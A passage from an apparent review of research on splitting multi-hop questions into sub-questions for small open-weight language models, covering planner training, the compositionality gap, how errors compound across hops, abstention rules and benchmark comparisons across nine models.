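| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on panel plans | 1.5 | 42.1 | 1.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on panel plans | 2.2 | 44.8 | 2.2 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.8 | 44.4 | 0.7 | 46.4 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned on human plans | 18.5 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 42.5 |

Exact match with the reference plans is nearly useless for choosing a decomposer. Flan-T5 matches them about eight times as often as the fine-tuned Llama, but its plans lead to fewer correct answers on both datasets.

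The panel helped because no small model was reliably good at planning. Among the four models' plans, Gemma's led to the best answers on BREAK and the worst on MuSiQue. The panel rated Phi's plans lowest on BREAK and Gemma's lowest on MuSiQue, and those plans also led to the worst final answers. When Han and Gardent replaced the panel with four weaker models, the new panel picked worse plans. Adding those models to the original four brought no improvement.

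Fine-tuning raised Llama's score by 4 to 5 points, enough to match GPT-4o as a planner. The gain from Llama's improved plans was about the same when Qwen2.5 7B was the answering model. Fine-tuning Qwen as the planner helped less, adding 0.4 to 2.5 points across both answering models. The fine-tuned planners also worked better on unfamiliar questions than the Flan-T5 table might suggest. Llama fine-tuned on one dataset's panel plans matched or beat prompted Llama on the other dataset, but Qwen did not do so consistently.

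All of these answers came from supplied passages, so they are weak evidence of how a model performs when it has to remember the facts. Han and Gardent also don't report how often the model abstained, so it is unclear whether better plans made it decline more often or only answer correctly more often.

*From Complex to Simple* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used one small model to judge another's plans. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA proposed three next steps at a time, and a second copy scored them. This raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 43.5% to 61.3%. But each proposed step included its own sub-answer, so the scorer could reject bad arithmetic as well as bad planning, and the gain can't be attributed to planning alone.

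Luo and colleagues trained their planner by rewarding it for matching the number of sub-questions to the number of hops in the question. In a sample of 600 plans, needless sub-questions appeared in 5 with the reward and 25 without it. The reward also shortened plans for long questions, even though those plans were already too short. Plans for four-hop questions averaged 3.45 sub-questions without the reward and 3.20 with it. Accuracy on those questions still rose slightly, from 12.8% to 13.8%, so the number of sub-questions is a crude measure of a plan's quality.

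Revising the plan between searches raised scores more than adding a fixed plan did. On MuSiQue, the trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.1% with no explicit plan, 29.4% with a fixed plan, and 33.1% when it could rewrite the remaining sub-questions after each search. The three setups ranked the same on FRAMES and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with smaller gains.

### Splitting or solving: an older experiment

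Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, asked whether it is easier to teach a small model to split a question or to answer it. In their example, anyone who understands the question "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" can split it into two questions about ages and a comparison, but answering it requires knowing the ages. They therefore expected splitting to be easier to teach.

Their teacher was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the students were Vicuna-13B, slightly above the size limit for a small model here, and Mistral-7B. One version of each student learned to copy the teacher's plans, and another its worked answers. Without documents, the combinations scored as follows on Bamboogle's 125 questions.

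| Who writes the plan | Who answers | Vicuna-13B as student | Mistral-7B as student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (direct prompting) | Student | 33.6% | 40.0% |
| Student | Student | 29.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Student | 32.8% | 40.0% |
| Student | GPT-3.5 | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| Student trained to plan | GPT-3.5 | 52.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Student trained to answer | 31.2% | 40.8% |

GPT-3.5 scored 54.4% when it did both the planning and the answering. The student models trained to plan scored within three questions of that, above or below, while the scores of those trained to answer barely changed. When Wu and colleagues used the correct answers as training targets, the students trained to answer improved to 40.8% and 47.2%, still well below GPT-3.5.

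Planning also carried over to new material better than answering did. A Vicuna trained to plan on school mathematics wrote plans for DROP, a reading test. GPT-3.5 scored 51.1 with those plans and 55.7 with its own. A Vicuna trained to answer mathematics problems scored 8.0 on DROP. This looks like the opposite of the Flan-T5 result, but Wu and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they did not penalise a plan for its wording.

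Training Vicuna to write plans reduced its accuracy at answering from 32.8% to 17.6% on Bamboogle and from 28.4% to 6.0% on the mathematics problems. Someone who wants to use one small model for both jobs should therefore keep separate versions for planning and answering.

These models are old, so their exact scores are of little use for judging current ones, but the reason for the difference still applies. A few thousand examples can show a small model many of the general patterns used in making a plan, but they don't increase the number of facts it can store.

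### How much of the failure comes from planning

The most recent audit of plans by an open-weight model is in an appendix to Madhwal and colleagues' 2026 paper. They had Qwen2.5-72B write decompositions, then read 120 of them, 20 from each of six datasets, and judged 103 (85.8%) valid. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 91%. In an automatic comparison with the gold decompositions, Qwen's plans covered 86.9% of the required hops and contained about 8% more steps than needed.

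That model is roughly nine times the size of the small ones. Madhwal and colleagues did not audit any model of 10 billion parameters or fewer, and say only that automatic decomposition is less dependable for weaker models. So the share of faulty plans from a current 8-billion-parameter model is unknown, but it is probably higher than 14%.

Even so, bad planning can't be the main cause of wrong answers when small models answer from memory. When Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B plans from GPT-3.5, a better planner, its accuracy rose by 1.6 points (two questions). When they gave Mistral-7B's own plans to a better answerer, accuracy rose by 18.4 points. For Vicuna, the gains were 3.2 and 19.2 points. GPT-3.5's plans were surely not perfect, so these figures may understate the effect of bad planning. But even with the gold decompositions of Madhwal and colleagues, the three small models still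 got at least 75% of FRAMES questions wrong.

Results on other tasks are mostly similar. *SciTaRC* (2026) tested models on tables from scientific papers. Even when given a correct plan, no model exceeded about 49% accuracy, and in every model a correct plan fixed fewer than half of the failures. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) classified 169 failures that an 8-billion-parameter model made on school mathematics problems while following a plan. The plan was at fault in 16% of them, and in 59% the plan was right but the arithmetic was wrong.

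Planning matters more once the model can look things up. Luo and colleagues traced 29% of the failures of earlier search-trained models to bad or missing queries and 63% to misread or irrelevant documents. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) identifies decomposition as the bottleneck. When a large model wrote the sub-questions, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to search and report back, did so better than the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

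*SCOPE* (2026) found something similar for written policies, where the text supplies the facts. Once a policy was split into simple checks, accuracy depended much less on which model ran them. Weaker models needed more checks, presumably simpler ones, so a plan that suits a large model may be too coarse for a small one.

For a small model working from memory, a better planner is likely to raise accuracy by a few points, but most of the wrong answers will remain. When the model can search, bad planning may account for around a third of the failures, or more if the answering model has been trained for its role.

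## Answering the sub-questions and combining the answers

A good plan for splitting up a question can help when a model has every fact it needs but still gets the answer wrong, though it can't supply a missing fact. Each sub-question is also another chance to make a mistake, so splitting questions can lower overall accuracy.

### Knowing both facts without joining them

Ofir Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong when asked directly, out of those whose hops it answers correctly one at a time. For example, a model may correctly answer that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born.

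Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in open-weight models that had to answer without writing any steps. The 1-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family failed 72% of the questions whose parts it could answer. The gap fell to 39% at 405 billion parameters, with no improvement after 70 billion. In OLMo 2, another open-weight family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. Two of the four tasks behind these averages involved arithmetic or translation, so the figures don't measure only how well models join facts.

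A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined the facts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may say "the United States" only because her name and that country often appear together in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that 85% of Press's celebrity questions allowed this kind of shortcut. They built a new set without such questions and tested 41 models on it, including open-weight ones with 2 to 123 billion parameters.

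On two-hop questions where it knew both facts, GPT-4o answered 7.6% correctly without written steps and 92.8% with them. The first figure is low partly because the linking fact is a year in about 96% of the questions. The best models combined the facts without written steps more than 80% of the time when the linking fact was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. A model's compositionality gap therefore depends on the questions, and a figure from one set may not apply to another.

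### Why written steps help

A language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers before it produces each word. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined these layers in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models as the models completed phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Early layers identified the performer, John Lennon, and later layers identified his spouse, Yoko Ono. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the linking name became readable at about layer 9 when the model succeeded and layer 12 when it failed. Two of the six models showed no such delay.

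To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues fed the model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the cases where the model could produce both facts but had failed to combine them. These percentages are upper limits because a case counted as a success if any pair of layers worked, and picking the right pair requires already having the answer.

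Experiments with small models trained from scratch on made-up facts point to training as a cause. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on some facts that appeared in two-hop examples and others that appeared only on their own. The model learned all of them, but it consistently failed new two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own. The upper layers had learned to output an answer that lower layers had already found, and had not been trained to look up such a fact themselves.

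Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a similar model to answer two-hop questions it had previously failed, without changing its design. They added a second copy of every fact to the training data, with a placeholder that moved the fact to the position where a second hop occurs. Accuracy on those questions rose from near zero to perfect. The method worked only when the facts from the two-hop examples also appeared in the new format. Nobody has shown that it works on ordinary language, and a person who downloads a finished model can't change its training data.

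Writing down the intermediate answer avoids the problem. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model can process it from the first layer, and finding his spouse is an ordinary one-hop question. Yang and colleagues suspect this is the main reason written steps work so well.

### How mistakes multiply

Suppose the model answers each of n hops correctly with probability p, and a mistake on one hop makes mistakes on the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that the whole chain is right is then

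$$P(\text{all hops right}) = p^n$$

For two hops, p = 0.8 gives 0.64, and p = 0.5 gives only 0.25.

| Chance of getting each hop right | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Splitting improves accuracy only if this product exceeds the model's accuracy when asked directly. A model that answers 64% of two-hop questions correctly without splitting must get more than 80% of the hops right to improve. If it answers only 20% correctly without splitting, 45% per hop is enough. Splitting can therefore help a weak model even when its sub-answers are often wrong.

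The compositionality gap shows where the gain comes from. Let b be the share of questions for which the model can answer both hops, and g its gap. Let s be the share it gets right directly despite missing a hop, through shortcuts or lucky guesses. Its direct accuracy is

$$d = b(1-g) + s$$

A chain that always combines its sub-answers correctly, and never reaches a correct answer by luck, has accuracy b, so it beats direct prompting when bg is greater than s. With b = 0.5, g = 0.6 and s = 0.05, splitting the question raises accuracy from 25% to 50%. With the same b but g = 0.1 and s = 0.08, it lowers accuracy from 53% to 50%. A model that already joins facts well gains little from splitting and loses the answers it would have got right by luck.

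### Where the product formula fails

The formula assumes that hops succeed or fail independently. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, provide the numbers to check this. They asked models the two halves of each Bamboogle question separately, with the correct first answer written into the second half, and also asked them the whole question using chain of thought. The table shows results for five small models, with the product calculated from the first two columns.

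| Model | First hop | Second hop | Product | Both hops right | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 60.8% | 49.6% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| GeneralReasoner 4B | 62.4% | 52.8% | 32.9% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 73.6% | 49.5% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| SimpleRL 8B | 67.2% | 71.2% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 63.2% | 45.6% | 28.8% | 42.4% | 36.8% |

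In all five, the model got both hops right more often than the product predicts. The likely reason is that well-known subjects tend to be linked to other well-known subjects, and obscure ones to obscure ones. A model that knows who founded a company, for example, probably also knows where that founder was born. The product therefore underestimates a chain's accuracy on a set of questions that mixes well-known and obscure subjects.

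The values in the last two columns are close for most of the models, so little of the compositionality gap remains on these questions once a model writes out its reasoning. Across the 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues compared, more than 80% of the failures on Bamboogle involved a hop that the model also got wrong when asked about it separately, so the main remaining problem is missing facts.

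Models can still fail to combine the answers when the steps are of different kinds. Alazraki and colleagues wrote questions that need everyday knowledge and then one sum. For example, given a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical goods? Llama 3.1 8B got both steps right on 68.3% of these questions when given each step separately, but answered only 33.3% of the whole questions correctly, even with chain of thought. Self-ask, which also uses a single output, raised this to 44.4%. Separate calls could in principle reach 68.3%, because the hand-written second step already includes the list of electrical items, but only if a decomposer wrote sub-questions as good as the human ones.

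Accuracy can also fall faster than the formula predicts. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions from the inside out. When it wrote out the steps, it got 66% right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. If it had handled each further level as reliably as the first, the last two figures would have been 44% and 29%. The steps became harder as the expressions grew, and more of the output was malformed, often with unbalanced brackets.

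Written steps still beat direct answers by a wide margin. GPT-3 scored only 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly. Padding the direct prompt with spaces gave the model as much room for computation as the written steps did, but made the scores slightly worse, so the benefit came from the content of the steps.

### One missing fact

Suppose a small model is asked when the writer of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born. It doesn't know who wrote the book, but its prompt requires an answer to every sub-question. The first call returns "Michael Morpurgo", who has also written children's novels about war. A program copies the name into the second sub-question, which becomes "When was Michael Morpurgo born?" The model correctly answers "1943", but the answer to the original question is 1971.

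Only the first statement in the chain is fabricated. The second is correct but about the wrong person, so checking it alone would not reveal the mistake. The final answer can still be right by luck if the wrong author was born in the right year. This is much more likely with yes/no questions, where a chain built on a wrong name may still have an even chance of reaching the correct answer.

The kind of wrong name the model produces probably matters. A made-up author might trigger the "unknown" signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, leading the model to decline the second sub-question, whereas a famous author would trigger the "known" signal and the model would answer confidently. Since small models mainly retain well-known facts, their wrong guesses may often be famous names, which are harder to catch.

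Supplying passages and good sub-questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (2022), Patel, Mishra and colleagues split 50 questions from each of eight datasets by hand and had GPT-3 answer the sub-questions, mostly with a passage in the prompt. Exact match rose from 70% to 76% on HotpotQA, a gain of three questions out of 50. It rose from 47% to 76% on DROP, which often requires arithmetic, and from 63% to 85% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions with unstated steps.

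The largest gain, from 27% to 82%, was on mathematics problems from MathQA, but it is weak evidence about the model because the people who split the problems took the formula from the dataset's own solution, and a calculator did the arithmetic.

Patel and colleagues read the answers themselves and found that splitting the questions corrected more than 60% of the errors the models had made on the original versions. This figure does not account for any correct answers that became wrong after splitting. Most of the remaining errors came from an earlier sub-answer, often because the model had picked the wrong words from the passage or made an incomplete list at the first step.

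One question was how many cities Venice tried to take in a war against the Ottomans. The reference answer is ten, but GPT-3 answered three when asked directly. When the question was split into sub-questions, it listed 13 places, three of which the Ottomans had attacked, and then miscounted the list as 14.

Another chain contained no false statements but was still scored as an error. The question asked for the birth date of "one of the founder" of the Congo Reform Association, and the reference answer was Roger Casement's, 1 September 1864. GPT-3 named a different founder, Henry Grattan Guinness, and correctly gave his birth year as 1861. Some apparent error propagation therefore comes from sub-questions with several right answers, only one of which leads to the reference answer.

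Adding steps did not reliably lower scores in these tests. Splitting a question further means more steps, but each is easier to answer correctly. The best number of sub-questions depends on the model, and Patel and colleagues suggest finer splits for weaker models.

### When a sub-answer is "I don't know"

So far the model has had to answer every sub-question. If it may decline, the program needs a rule for what to do next. Copying the reply into the next sub-question produces "When was I don't know born?", and a model instructed to answer will probably make something up. Repeating the same sub-question may not help either. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their model sometimes repeated an unanswered sub-question instead of rewording it, and failed again.

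When a model declines a sub-question, the safest rule is to stop and return "I don't know" for the whole question. Suppose that on each of two hops a model is right 50% of the time, wrong 20% of the time and declines 30% of the time. Suppose also that it always guesses wrong when forced to answer instead of declining.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer every sub-question | 25% | 75% | 0% |
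| Stops at the first "I don't know" | 25% | 24% | 51% |

The stopping rule cuts the error rate by two thirds without adding any right answers. Real models would lose some accuracy under the rule, because some forced guesses are right. Abstentions also increase with every hop, and with four hops the same model would abstain on 76% of questions.

A program could instead use the direct answer when a hop fails. That would restore the correct answers the model reaches through shortcuts, but also the guesses that the stopping rule removes. Neither rule helps with the Morpurgo example, where the model never declined.

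### More false statements, more right conclusions

Decomposition can increase the number of false statements even when the model is right more often, because a decomposed answer makes several claims instead of one. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 two-hop questions right when it answers directly, so it makes 75 false statements. With the questions split, it gets each hop right 60% of the time and therefore reaches 36 right conclusions. Its 300 statements now include 40 false first sub-answers, 40 false second sub-answers and 64 false conclusions, for a total of 144 false statements, nearly twice as many as before.

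Splitting the question lowers the share of false statements from 75% to 48%. A study that counts false statements per reply would still find that splitting increases fabrication, while one that scores the share of supported statements would find the opposite. In the conclusion alone, the error rate falls from 75% to 64%.

EleutherAI's arithmetic test shows the same pattern in real output. At two levels of nesting, 59% of the steps in well-formed solutions were wrong, but the final answer was right nine times as often as with direct prompting. Each solution needed at least two steps, so these solutions contained more than one false statement on average.

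### One context or several

Whether the model answers the sub-questions together or separately affects its accuracy and how closely its answer follows its reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the two methods on a closed Anthropic model from 2023, built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, including HotpotQA, from which they kept only the yes/no questions.

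Three tests measured faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects the way the model reached its answer. The first cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still chose the same answer. The second inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue and counted how often the final answer changed. The third added something misleading to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured the change in accuracy. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table, so −3.6 is better than −16.0.

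| Measure | Chain of thought | Single-call decomposition | Separate-call decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change with a misleading prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Separate calls gave the most faithful reasoning and the lowest accuracy of the three methods. They were still more accurate than direct prompting with worked examples, which scored 79.7%. But on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, separate calls scored 85.7% and direct prompting 88.0%, so splitting lowered accuracy on questions that didn't need it. Some accuracy was lost because some sub-questions made no sense without the original question.

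Single-call decomposition was nearly as accurate as chain of thought and much more sensitive to inserted mistakes. But when the user suggested a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 29.1 points, compared with 21.3 for chain of thought and 9.2 for separate calls. A list of sub-questions therefore offers little protection if the model can see the misleading hint while answering them.

Reasoning is faithful if it shows how the model actually reached its answer, even if that answer is wrong. The chain from Morpurgo to 1943 is faithful in this sense, but its answer is wrong. A model can also recall the right year through a shortcut and then invent an explanation for it, in which case the answer is true but the reasoning is unfaithful.

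The inserted-mistake test rewards a model for relying on its written steps, which is harmful when facts are missing because the model will also rely on a fabricated step. The 33.6% for separate calls therefore partly measures how readily errors spread along the chain. Faithful reasoning helps a person find a false step afterwards, but it doesn't make a false step less likely.

These results come from one closed model that chose from listed options, so they don't show which arrangement is better for a small open-weight model that must recall facts without them. In the closed-book tests by Madhwal and colleagues, neither arrangement was always better. Llama 3.1 8B gained 18.5 points on Bamboogle with a single call and 26.7 with separate calls, while Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points on HotpotQA with a single call and lost 5.3 with separate calls.

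## Gains and losses when open-weight models answer from memory

The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B come from a larger comparison in which Madhwal and colleagues asked nine models 1,433 questions in three ways. Decomposition raised the overall accuracy of all six open-weight models by about 4 to 13 percentage points, but at least half of every model's answers were still wrong. The gains also depended on sub-questions that people had checked.

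### Nine models, six datasets

The open-weight models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The closed ones were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the nine models could look anything up.

Madhwal and colleagues used 163 questions from CRAG (a 2024 benchmark for systems that retrieve documents), nearly all of Bamboogle, and random samples of 300 questions each from HotpotQA, FRAMES, Mintaka and MuSiQue. They then removed questions that were ambiguous, that depended on the current date, or whose decomposition did not lead to the answer. They removed 55 of the 1,488 questions, 26 of them from HotpotQA.

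Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the gold decompositions, translating a dataset's own steps when the dataset included them, and people checked every decomposition. The same model also graded the answers.

The direct prompt requires a single line with no reasoning shown. The single-call prompt includes the whole plan and a few worked examples from the same dataset. With separate calls, the original question appears only in the last call, which combines the answers.

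Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for direct prompting, a single call and separate calls, in that order. The last column pools all 1,433 questions.

| Model | MuSiQue | FRAMES | CRAG | HotpotQA | Mintaka | Bamboogle | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.8 / 20.3 / 13.5 | 11.9 / 18.5 / 13.7 | 25.1 / 33.1 / 24.5 | 24.1 / 27.7 / 24.4 | 40.9 / 55.7 / 50.7 | 15.6 / 35.8 / 36.6 | 22.3 / 31.5 / 26.6 |
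| Qwen3-8B | 11.7 / 13.5 / 15.2 | 11.6 / 23.9 / 25.0 | 19.6 / 23.9 / 21.5 | 21.7 / 22.6 / 16.4 | 24.6 / 39.6 / 33.9 | 12.2 / 37.4 / 32.8 | 17.2 / 26.0 / 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 / 16.2 / 16.4 | 8.9 / 17.4 / 18.8 | 27.6 / 35.6 / 41.7 | 25.3 / 26.3 / 27.5 | 33.3 / 54.7 / 58.0 | 21.3 / 39.8 / 48.0 | 20.4 / 30.6 / 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0 / 22.2 / 19.9 | 14.3 / 23.2 / 21.5 | 27.0 / 37.4 / 35.6 | 31.4 / 30.7 / 27.7 | 38.6 / 59.1 / 53.4 | 18.7 / 44.7 / 43.9 | 24.8 / 35.4 / 32.5 |
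| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5 / 34.0 / 31.2 | 26.6 / 39.2 / 40.6 | 41.7 / 49.1 / 52.1 | 41.3 / 46.0 / 42.8 | 61.6 / 69.6 / 74.3 | 45.5 / 72.4 / 68.3 | 39.6 / 49.8 / 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1 / 25.9 / 26.2 | 17.4 / 29.4 / 29.0 | 31.9 / 40.5 / 41.1 | 34.9 / 36.1 / 36.1 | 53.7 / 68.3 / 71.8 | 31.7 / 58.5 / 61.0 | 32.3 / 41.8 / 42.8 |

Decomposing questions within a single call beat direct prompting in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, and decomposing them across separate calls did so in 33. The effect varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 21.3% to 48.0% on Bamboogle, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 21.7% to 16.4% on HotpotQA.

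Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate calls on all six datasets, but Mistral 7B did better with a single call on five of them. Anyone choosing between these methods for a particular small model would have to test both.

### Larger models gain about as much

Among the open-weight models, size made little difference to the gain in points. A single call raised the overall score of every model from 7 to 72 billion parameters by 8.8 to 10.6 points. Because the larger models started with fewer wrong answers, a similar gain removed a larger share of them, 14% to 17% for the three larger models compared with 11% to 13% for the three smaller ones.

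Decomposition made up for a fourfold difference in size between Qwen3 models, but not for a ninefold difference between Llama models. Qwen3-8B with a single call scored 26.0% overall, slightly more than Qwen3-32B with direct prompting (24.8%). Llama 3.1 8B with separate calls scored 33.3% overall, while Llama 3.3 70B without them scored 39.6%. The smaller Llama answered about three more questions correctly on Bamboogle and tied on CRAG, but it was far behind on HotpotQA (27.5% against 41.3%).

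This fits the idea that the method helps a model use facts but doesn't supply them. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Chinese. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored higher than smaller ones, accuracy fell as the number of hops rose, and every model did better on the sub-questions than on the questions built from them.

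### Why the datasets differ so much

Across the six open-weight models, a single call added an average of 24 points on Bamboogle, 16 on Mintaka, 10 on FRAMES, 8 on CRAG, 6 on MuSiQue and 2 on HotpotQA. With separate calls, the benchmarks ranked in the same order, but HotpotQA scores fell by about half a point on average.

These are net figures. Decomposition corrected many wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong. Madhwal and colleagues also report, for each model and dataset, how many of the right direct answers matched the decomposed answer and how many didn't. A decomposed answer that differs from a right answer is nearly always wrong, so these counts can be used to estimate roughly how many answers changed in each direction. The table gives these estimates for Llama 3.1 8B with separate calls.

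| Dataset | Questions | Right when asked directly | Repaired | Spoiled | Right with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 123 | 26 | 39 | 6 | 59 |
| Mintaka | 298 | 99 | 95 | 21 | 173 |
| HotpotQA | 274 | 69 | 30 | 24 | 75 |
| CRAG | 163 | 45 | 40 | 17 | 68 |
| FRAMES | 293 | 26 | 44 | 15 | 55 |
| MuSiQue | 282 | 26 | 35 | 15 | 46 |
| All | 1,433 | 291 | 283 | 98 | 476 |

Llama therefore lost about a third of the answers it had got right directly, and gained almost three times as many new ones.

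On Bamboogle and Mintaka, decomposition corrected at least 40% of the wrong answers. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes Bamboogle's questions as needing exactly two steps each and being hard to answer with shortcuts. One question in Mintaka is about the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. A small model may well have stored both facts and fail only to combine them.

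On MuSiQue, whose questions have up to four hops and often concern obscure people, decomposition repaired only 14% of the wrong answers.

HotpotQA is an exception. Llama's repair rate on it was 15%, about the same as on MuSiQue, which suggests that Llama was missing a similar share of the facts. But Llama also had many more correct direct answers that decomposition could turn wrong. Some of these may have been guesses, because HotpotQA includes comparison questions, which ask a model to pick one of two named things or answer yes or no. A model that knows neither fact can still be right about half the time, and decomposition would remove some of those correct guesses. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Madhwal and colleagues don't separate comparison questions from the rest.

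The same arithmetic for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA gives about 11 answers repaired and 26 spoiled. If repairs and losses were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. With 72 comparisons in the open-weight results, one or two such splits could occur by chance, so the loss is weak evidence that separate calls harm this model in particular. The evidence that separate calls bring almost no gain on HotpotQA is much stronger, because the result holds for all six models.

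### The wrong answers that remain

Llama 3.1 8B's score on MuSiQue rose from 9.2% to 16.4%, a large relative improvement, but the model still failed to answer 236 of 282 questions correctly, or about five in six. Across all six datasets, its wrong answers fell from about 80 to 67 per hundred questions.

Nearly all of these wrong answers are probably fabrications, because the direct prompt, the single-call prompt and the prompt for each sub-question all tell the model to answer even if it is unsure. Only the last call, which turns the chain into a final answer, lacks this instruction. The judge can mark an answer only right or wrong, so any refusal counts as wrong, and Madhwal and colleagues do not count refusals separately.

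Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer at least once. Asked for the paternal grandfather of a man named Anwer Ali, it answered "Unknown" to both sub-questions and to the whole question. The small models may occasionally have done the same. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini still declined about 1.5% of the questions under a similar instruction.

A few other answers may have been marked wrong because the question or its reference answer is flawed. The reference answer for Anwer Ali is Ahmad Shah Bahadur, who is treated as the father of the Mughal emperor Muhammad Shah but was actually his son. Another question is about the area of the most populous city in Punjab. GPT-5.1 answered for Lahore, in Pakistan's Punjab, and gave 1,772 square kilometres, a common figure for that city. The reference answer of 310 seems to be for Ludhiana, in India's Punjab. Such cases matter when a model is right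 85% of the time, but they can explain only a small part of an 84% error rate.

The instruction to answer matters more because it turns "I don't know" into a guess, so these error rates are higher than a user would see from a model that was free to decline. Decomposition gave small models more right answers when they had to answer, but the experiment can't show whether it would also have reduced confident mistakes if they could decline.

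### Why the strongest closed models gained nothing

GPT-5.1 scored 72.1% overall with direct prompting and 72.2% with a single call. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.7 points from a single call, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2.5. Separate calls lowered all three scores by 3 to 4 points. These models were among the strongest available in late 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which the strongest models already carry out the necessary steps internally. GPT-5.1 had little room to improve on Bamboogle, where it got 84.5% right directly. But it got only 53.9% right on MuSiQue, and a single call added just 0.4 points there, so a lack of room to improve can't be the full explanation.

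Missing facts account for much of the rest. When GPT-5.1's direct and single-call answers disagreed, both were wrong in 67% of cases. The plan corrected a wrong direct answer in 15% and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 18%. The split was almost the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with gains and losses both at 16.7%.

The errors that the plan fixed look like failures to organise known facts. One question asks how many more career home runs the player with the highest slugging percentage in 1954 hit than the first African American in Major League Baseball. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 142 when asked directly. With the plan, it identified the players as Willie Mays (660 home runs) and Jackie Robinson (141) and subtracted correctly to get 519.

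The losses often start with a false first hop, as in the Morpurgo example. The same model gave the correct date, 5 August 1948, when asked directly when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. With the plan, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and gave his birthday. In another loss, it answered the Yosemite question with Salesforce Tower instead of Wilshire Grand Center. Madhwal and colleagues call this outdated information, but Salesforce Tower is the newer building. Wilshire Grand Center is taller only if one counts its spire, since Salesforce Tower has the higher roof.

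The gain might vanish for a simpler reason, which is that the direct prompt didn't keep these models from reasoning before they answered. It forbids visible reasoning, but GPT-5.1 ran at a medium reasoning setting and could work through the steps in hidden reasoning. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* also classes Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model that reasons at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash can run with or without such reasoning, and Madhwal and colleagues don't state which setting they used.

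The gain did not shrink between 7 and 72 billion parameters, but it disappeared in models that differ from the others in more than size. If hidden reasoning caused it to disappear, size had little to do with the change. Separating the two explanations would require running the same questions on an open-weight model with its reasoning switched on and then off.

### What the prompts contribute

The gold decompositions make decomposition look better than it would in real use. They remove bad planning and settle what an ambiguous question means, which the direct prompt leaves to the model. Discarding questions whose plans didn't work also favours decomposition, but the effect must be small because under 4% of questions were removed.

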